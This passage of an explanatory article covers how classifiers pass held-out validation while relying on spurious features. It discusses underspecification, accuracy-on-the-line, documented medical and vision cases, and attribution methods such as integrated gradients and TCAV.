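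Shortcuts also appear in newer kinds of model, such as reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines reward models that judge pictures and text together but had learned shortcuts that use only the text. These shortcuts worked well on tests from the training distribution and poorly elsewhere. A training method that counters them raised average accuracy across six unfamiliar settings from 68.1% to 78.5%.

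### Same score, different features

Even when the core features are sufficient, a high score doesn't show whether a particular network uses them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. When these models use different features, which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details of training.

D'Amour and colleagues explain the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person would infect per day at the start, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks of data equally well. But with the first pair of values,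 about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 1.5% will.

The team then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other random parts of training. Accuracy on the ordinary validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images only weakly predicted how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

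A typical pair of these networks also gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet images, but on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

These results show that the networks had learned to respond to pictures differently, but not which features they used. The team's language experiments are more informative because they test for one spurious feature. The team trained five copies of BERT, a language model that developers adapt to specific tasks, and adapted each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The resulting 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%.

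The team then gave the models sentences that mention two people, one of them by profession. The wording settles whom "she" refers to, but a model could rely on stereotypes instead. The team measured how closely each model's bias for a profession tracked the percentage of women who work in it. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Models with a higher correlation were hardly more or less accurate than the others (the rank correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order), so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have been choosing almost at random with respect to gender bias.

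The same happened with another 100 models, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracies on a standard test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. D'Amour and colleagues also tested them on HANS, a stress test whose sentence pairs share many words whether or not one sentence follows from the other. The models' rankings on the two tests were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

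If equally accurate models differ in how much they rely on a stereotype, then avoiding it need not reduce accuracy. Simplicity bias is also not the whole explanation, because the same architecture and data produced models that relied on the stereotype to quite different degrees.

The problem persists in models newer than BERT. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that large language models adapted to standard language tasks vary significantly between seeds, both in overall scores and in answers to individual questions. The paper also cites a 2022 review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed, so their readers could not tell how much of a model's behaviour was due to chance. Underspecification implies that a validator should approve one trained model rather than the training procedure, because retraining with the same code and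 data but a new seed may change the features the model uses while barely changing its score.

### Accuracy on the line

Models with higher held-out accuracy often do better on other data too, which is the best argument for trusting held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on held-out data and on data from a different distribution. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitably stretched scale, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

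They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and a later reconstruction of it, R² was 0.997, and for ImageNet and its reconstruction it was 0.996. These shifts are mild because the new pictures imitate the old ones, but R² was still 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch.

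The line meant that models kept their order under the shift, even though their accuracy usually fell. If a developer can expect such a line, the model with the best held-out score is also the right one to choose for the new data. A similar tendency holds for language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as so predictable that the researchers statistically remove the effect of held-out performance before comparing results on unfamiliar datasets.

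Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified setting with two classes and bell-shaped data:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_D).

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a position on the standard bell curve, α is the factor by which the shift scales the signal that separates the classes, and γ is the factor by which it scales the noise. With α at 0.7 and γ at 1, as in one of their simulations, a model with 95% held-out accuracy would fall to about 87.5%, and one with 92% to about 83.7%. If the move to the shelter had been a shift of this kind, the developer would have been right to pick the model with 95%.

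The formula assumes that, apart from the scaling, the shift's direction is random and unrelated to the classifier. The shelter violates this assumption because the only thing that changed was the feature the ball rule depends on. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the linear relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Where the shelter's staff leave the balls has much the same effect, though the staff are not adversaries.

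These results can be consistent with the random-seed experiments, partly because the two teams tested different shifts. Miller and colleagues also compared models over a wide range of accuracies, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were nearly tied. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift was 0.22 among the ResNet-50 networks and 0.47 among copies of a larger network. Held-out accuracy is probably good for discarding weak models but unreliable for choosing between two strong ones.

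### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours. The external test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the images from that hospital.

In other cases the line slopes downward, meaning that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse under a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They point out that researchers who choose models by held-out accuracy will miss the best models in such cases, which could make the problem look rarer than it is. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with irrelevant features,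 can be enough to reverse the slope. More data does not reliably fix this, and they warn that it may even make the reversal worse.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) challenge what the line was supposed to show. They argue that most of the standard datasets for testing models under shift do not include harmful changes in spurious correlations. Using these datasets is like testing the ball rule on pictures from a second website for dog toys. The rule would pass, but passing would not show whether it used the dog. They also derive the conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears under those conditions.

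This is a strong objection to treating the line as evidence that models have learned the right features, but a weaker one to choosing models by held-out accuracy. If most shifts in use are as mild as those in the standard datasets, the model with the best held-out score will still usually be the best choice. The derivation can't establish how often real shifts reverse a spurious correlation.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that even in datasets where models with higher held-out accuracy do better on the external test overall, they can do worse on subsets of it. To find these subsets, they trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which external test examples each model got right. The table gives the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3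 or lower between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

| Task and external test | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour images from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
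| Tumour images from a different new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wild animals at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, where the task is to detect any abnormal finding, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole external test but −0.60 on the subset of 77%. Both can be true because overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size. If a model with better held-out accuracy loses 2 points on the 77% and gains 15 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy changes by 0.77 × (−2) + 0.23 × 15, a gain of about 1.9 points, even though it is worse for most patients.

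Anyone who searches thousands of images for a reversed trend might find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by using one set of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The cause is less certain. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the frequency of some conditions, but the tumour images came with too little information to explain what the models had learned.

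MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations alone do not show this, because a correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency across many models, and the top model may well be an exception.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. The reversal disappeared, and the correlations on the same subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this is not evidence of robustness, because the models' earlier training may have included all of the data or none of it, and in either case familiar data can't be compared with unfamiliar data.

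Another response would be to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data directly. Several methods do this without labels, for example from the model's confidence in its outputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods fail on datasets whose groups differ by a strong spurious correlation. On another dataset, divided by category and without such a correlation, the methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The shelter would probably have to label some of its own photographs to find out that it had bought the wrong classifier.

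## Which models passed validation on features that later failed them?

The classifier in the shelter example is invented, but researchers have documented several real models that scored well on held-out data while relying on the wrong features. How much each case proves depends on where the model failed. A failure in live use is the best evidence of practical harm, if someone traces it to the feature. A failure on an external test, which uses data from a different source such as another hospital, suggests that the model would have gone wrong in use there. In a constructed test, researchers edit inputs or write new ones to break a suspected correlation. Such a test can be very good evidence of what a model relies on, but inputs like these may seldom occur in practice.

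Few cases, if any, belong in the first group. None of the cases below is a failure in live use that anyone has traced to a spurious feature. Two sets of X-ray models failed external tests, and most of the other evidence comes from constructed tests.

### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network that had already learned from ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in a picture as a list of statistics and applies a linear formula to them. On the test pictures, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% for horses and the network had 81.60%. (Average precision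 measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain a horse above pictures that don't.)

Heat maps showed that the network responded mainly to the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier responded mainly to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. When the team removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled it a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it labeled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network.

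Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

The edited pictures are strong evidence that the classifier used the tag, but weaker evidence about how much of its score depended on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested individual pictures and did not report a new score for the whole test set. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write that removing the tags would significantly reduce the classifier's measured accuracy, but give no figure. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have also used other features. When Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically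 grouped the classifier's heat maps, they found that it responded to the horse and rider in some pictures and to show-jumping hurdles in others.

The Fisher vector classifier nearly matched the network on horses but was far behind on other animals, at 42% against 76% for dogs and 48% against 61% for cows. This discrepancy might have led someone to question the horse score. But the classifier also did well on cars and trains, so a good score for one category was not suspicious in itself, and the tags went unnoticed for almost a decade.

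The deep network had a similar fault. It accepted only square pictures, so the developers filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the border. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the heat maps by eye, and found it only by grouping the maps automatically.

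### Shared words in pairs of sentences

Language models that classify whether one sentence follows from another can rely on a similar shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that such models output "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. This rule often works, but it fails for "The judge was thanked by the lawyer," which does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer."

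To test their suspicion, they built HANS, the stress test that D'Amour and colleagues later used. The two sentences in each HANS pair share words, but the second follows from the first in only half of the pairs. The four models tested included BERT, which had scored about 84% on ordinary held-out pairs. The models were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, they mostly still answered that it did, and scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

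McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS pairs from templates, so the results are weak evidence of how often BERT would have made this mistake with ordinary text. But unfamiliar sentences alone would not explain why the errors went so consistently in the predicted direction. Adding similar pairs to the training data improved the models a great deal, which suggests that they had failed largely because the original data lacked counterexamples.

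### Backgrounds in pictures of crops

More recent evidence from farming is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four types of convolutional network on each of eight plant datasets, then tested them on whole held-out images and on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and centre of each image. The corners mostly show soil, sky or other vegetation, so a network that recognised only the plant should do little better than chance on them. The table gives average accuracies.

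| Dataset | Classes | Whole picture | Patches | Chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% |
| Cassava | 5 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 77.5% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 44.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Oxford-102 | 102 | 86.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

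The networks beat chance on six of the eight datasets, but chance here means one divided by the number of classes. This baseline is too low when one class is much more common than the others, because a network can beat it by always predicting that class.

Something close to this seems to have happened with DeepWeeds. The networks' recall, the share of each class that they identified correctly, averaged about 11% across the nine classes. A network that gave the same answer for every patch would also average 11%, with 100% for one class and zero for the other eight. When Dalal and colleagues balanced the classes in the test set, accuracy on the patches fell close to chance.

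On WeedCrop, balancing reduced the accuracy of two of the four networks to almost exactly 50%, with an average precision across the two classes of about 25%. Precision is the share of a network's answers for a class that are right. A network that always gave the same answer would also average 25%, because its precision would be 50% for that class and zero for the other. The other two networks stayed above chance. The most dramatic row in the table shows accuracy barely falling when most of the plant disappears, but this is partly an effect of how the researchers measured it.

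OpenSprayer, a weed-spotting dataset from an aerial or spraying platform, is the most convincing case. All four networks stayed above chance on its patches after balancing, so they could get some information about the label from a small piece of the picture. This does not show that they needed the background, because a network might be able to use the soil when a patch contains nothing else and still rely on the plant when both are present. Testing this would require changing the background while keeping the plant the same. The patches from the centre can also contain part of the plant, and enlarged patches look unlike the training images.

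A background can also contain information that a network doesn't use. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites an earlier model that reached 49% accuracy on PlantVillage, where chance was 2.6%, after training on only eight background pixels from each picture. The networks in the patch experiment had trained on whole PlantVillage pictures but got only 12.9% on the patches, even though they had fewer classes to choose from. Either they had learned little about the backgrounds or the patches were a poor test of what they had learned.

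Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi then examined what the networks' internal units respond to. They tested 48,013 pairings of a unit with a measurable property of the patch, such as texture or edge strength, and 27.4% of these associations persisted on held-out images. The rate was 40.5% for Sugarcane and 19.2% for Cassava, even though the patch test had found more reliance on context for Cassava. Their November 2026 study did not test whether any of the models failed in new conditions.

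### Faults inherited from a pretrained model

Lapuschkin and colleagues thought that the deep network ignored the copyright tag partly because it had first learned from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied than PASCAL VOC. Pretraining can also introduce faults. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) examines models that learn from images without labels. Some turn an image into a general-purpose numerical summary that developers can use to build other models. Others look for anomalies, such as a defect in a manufactured part.

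In tests on medical and industrial images, both kinds of model relied on spurious features. Models that used them performed significantly worse when the researchers changed the data in plausible ways or altered the mix of subgroups. These were constructed tests, but the finding matters for validation because many developers may build on the same pretrained model. A developer who checks only the labelled data for a new task could miss a fault already in the pretrained model.

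### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested chest X-ray models on data from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays, which were not in its training data.

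It also did worse within each of the hospitals it had trained on than on the pooled test set, even though that set contains only X-rays from those two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, and in the pooled set the two X-rays in most of these pairs come from different hospitals.

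Using the shares of pneumonia at each hospital, about 73% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model that knew only the hospital would get all of these right. It would have to guess on the 25% of pairs from a single hospital, and would get the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC would therefore be about

0.73 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a ranking that used only the hospital and ignored the X-ray completely.

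The same arithmetic can account for the network's score. Suppose a model puts every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ranks patients within each hospital as well as the real network did. About 18% of the pairs come from within Mount Sinai and 7% from within the NIH, so its AUC would be about

0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93.

This is close to the network's 0.931. Recognising the hospital would be enough to explain the difference between the pooled score and the scores within each hospital, though this does not prove that the network worked this way.

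Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right. Removing the tokens would not have prevented this, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

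The best evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited this comes from an experiment in which the team trained a network on each of five sets of 20,000 patients. Every set had half its patients from each hospital, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
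| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the network did about equally well on held-out data from the same hospitals and on the Indiana data. As the hospital became more informative, the network's held-out score rose and the gap between its two scores widened. A developer who chose by held-out AUC would have picked the network with the lowest Indiana score. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the gap, because the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

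Training a model for a single hospital might not avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish with perfect accuracy between X-rays taken on the wards with portable scanners and those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

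### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach by combining 408 X-rays from an online collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH X-rays that predated the disease.

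DeGrave and colleagues built another dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting that networks would find fewer shortcuts in more similar sources. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Choosing sources from the same region did not help. The networks were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from their own dataset, but on the other dataset the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other.

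The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They were checking whether the networks had learned real signs of disease that looked different in the other dataset. For instance, X-rays chosen for publication probably show clearer signs than those of people who merely tested positive. Simpler models had the same gap, so the networks' complexity didn't explain it.

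Heat maps highlighted features including the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the network's output for the negative X-ray from about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID-19 to about 50%. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The output for the positive X-ray fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the marker alone did not decide the result.

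This is one of the best-documented cases because it combines an external test with edited images. The external test shows that the networks did much worse on data from elsewhere, and the edits identify some of the features responsible. Neither shows exactly how much of the drop each feature caused.

Some shortcuts were less visible, such as differences in image sharpness or contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect such differences. The networks detected both between the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public dataset created by computer scientists. They detected neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, although those datasets could still have contained other kinds of shortcut.

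A model can also pass an external test by using the wrong features. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in the other dataset as in their own. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both datasets, recognising men could raise a network's score in both. Part of the external score of 0.70 or 0.76 may therefore have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give a similar example for a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detected the tube could do well at many hospitals but miss patients not yet treated, whom doctors most need to find.

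### Poor results in live use

The COVID-19 networks could have harmed patients if hospitals had relied on them, but there is little sign that hospitals did. Alex DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. One of the networks, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning was a major reason for that lack.

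None of these cases comes from a bank either, but that is only weak evidence that banks avoid the problem, since a bank that found such a fault in a lending model would have little reason to publish it.

The Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly in an external test after hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it, but nobody has shown that a spurious feature was to blame. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that its developer had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

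Reliance on spurious features could explain these numbers, but so could other factors. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from the developer, so the two sets of scores may partly measure different tasks. The Michigan patients may also have been harder to assess, or the relationship between real symptoms and sepsis may have differed between hospitals. To show that a spurious feature was responsible, researchers would have to identify it and find that the model's output changed with it, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

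*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on its original test set but 0.67 on a later set from the same institution. The later set included patients from 2021, when new variants and vaccines may have changed how the disease looked on an X-ray, so even a model that relied only on signs of disease could have lost accuracy.

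### Asthma patients who seemed to be at low risk

In the best-known medical example, the misleading correlation was real and would probably have held at other hospitals. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

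Another model, trained on the same data, learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their risk of death below that of other patients.

The neural networks had probably learned the same pattern. If a hospital had used one to decide whom to send home, it might have denied asthma patients the treatment that made them appear safe. The team decided the networks were too risky to use. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

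Asthma does bear on a patient's risk, so it is not a spurious feature like a copyright tag. The mistake was using a prediction that didn't fit the decision. The model estimated who would die if doctors treated everyone as usual, but the hospital needed to know who would be in danger without that treatment. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model with the same kind of additive structure that Sudjianto and Zhang recommend to banks. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and doctors could see asthma's contribution and remove it.

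An external test would probably have missed this fault, because doctors at other hospitals also give asthma patients extra care. The fault would have appeared in the death rate only after a hospital started acting on the predictions.

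## Can explanation methods show which features a model uses?

A deep network has no separate curve for asthma that a doctor could inspect, so researchers apply explanation methods to the trained network to find what its outputs depend on. The most common are attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input, or each internal unit, contributed to an output. Researchers often display the scores for a photograph as a heat map, like the ones that exposed the copyright tag.

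For an explanation method to be useful to a validator, its scores must reflect what the network does, not just look plausible, and a person must be able to notice a fault from them. Many methods do reasonably well when someone already suspects a particular feature, but much worse when nobody does.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score F for "dog". The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which that score changes when the brightness value xᵢ rises slightly and nothing else changes. Training uses the same kind of calculation, so software can compute the gradient for every pixel at once.

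The gradient only describes very small changes, which can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation attributes none of the output to x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

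Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any features, such as an all-black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and x gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The feature scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

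With two variables, it becomes harder to say what a score means. Suppose a bank's lending limit is the smaller of two amounts, one based on income (x₁) and one based on collateral (x₂), so that F = min(x₁, x₂). An applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Income is the smaller amount all along the path, so the gradient is always 1 for income and 0 for collateral:

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × 1 = 1

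IG₂ = (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

Another method, the Shapley value, adds the variables one at a time and averages each variable's effect over every possible order. If income comes first, the limit stays at 0 until collateral raises it to 1, so collateral gets the credit. If collateral comes first, income gets the credit, so on average each gets half. SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, is based on this idea. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one method's answer to the other's is somewhat subjective.

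Changing the baseline can also reverse the result. If the baseline is an applicant with the same income but no collateral, integrated gradients gives collateral a score of 1 and income a score of 0. Neither answer is wrong, but a validator who saw a zero beside "collateral" might conclude that the model ignores it. In a photograph, a black pixel always scores zero against an all-black baseline, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so a black tag would be blank on the heat map even if the classifier relied on it.

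Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, because they could not tell in experiments whether a strange result came from the model or the method. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it offers four replacement sets of axioms. These axiomatic arguments do not establish that the resulting attribution maps help anyone find a fault.

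### Heat maps of a randomised network

A heat map for an image of a dog can look convincing simply because it traces the dog's outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and found that some heat maps looked strikingly similar to it.

They proposed two checks. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, and looked for changes in the heat map. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining it. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

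The plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the team randomised.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the output, became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. A validator who judged by eye could have mistaken a map from a randomised network for a real explanation.

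The results of these checks depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed, so failing the original checks is not conclusive. Passing them is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong features.

### Influence inside the network

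Individual pixels are hard for a validator to interpret because a feature such as a dog's ear falls on different pixels in different photographs. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) instead examines units inside the network, which may respond to an ear wherever it appears.

They divided the network at a chosen layer. The first part, h, turns a picture x into a list of activations z, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. The influence of unit j is the average gradient of the output with respect to that unit's activation:

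χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ, taken at z = h(x)) P(x) dx.

P is the distribution of pictures that the analyst wants to explain, which could be a single photograph, every picture of a dog or the whole dataset. The analyst also chooses which output to explain. To find out why a network labelled a car "sports car" and not "convertible", Leino and colleagues measured influence on the difference between the scores for the two labels. The most influential unit responded to the part of the picture containing the car's hard top, a sensible feature for telling the two apart.

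To test the measure, they switched off units in order of influence, and the network's output fell quickly. It fell more slowly when they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients. This comparison slightly favours the internal units, because switching off a given share of units may be a more drastic change than removing the same share of pixels.

A second test, by Leino and colleagues, is more persuasive. They kept only the units in a layer that were most influential for a class. The full network had recognised 14% of chainsaw pictures, but the reduced network recognised 71%. Choosing units by how strongly they responded to chainsaws raised the figure to only 21%, so a unit can evidently be very active without affecting the output much.

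These tests show that the units matter to the output, but not that a person has correctly identified what a unit responds to. For example, the "hard top" unit might respond to glossy curved surfaces in general, and a validator would need to look at many more pictures to find out.

TruLens is software that implements this method, along with integrated gradients and GradCAM, for networks built with TensorFlow, PyTorch or Keras. Datta and colleagues used it to build an application for exploring the conceptual soundness of ready-made models. The original developers of TruLens later joined the research team at TruEra, which sells software for assessing models. TruEra oversees the distribution of TruLens but describes it as a free community project, not one of its products. The company had an interest in persuading people that explanations can establish soundness, so independent tests of such methods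 deserve more weight.

### Testing for a named concept

Validators usually want to ask about things with names, such as stripes or tennis balls. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV for this purpose. It measures how sensitive a class, such as "zebra", is to a concept that the user defines with examples:

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
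2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations at one layer.
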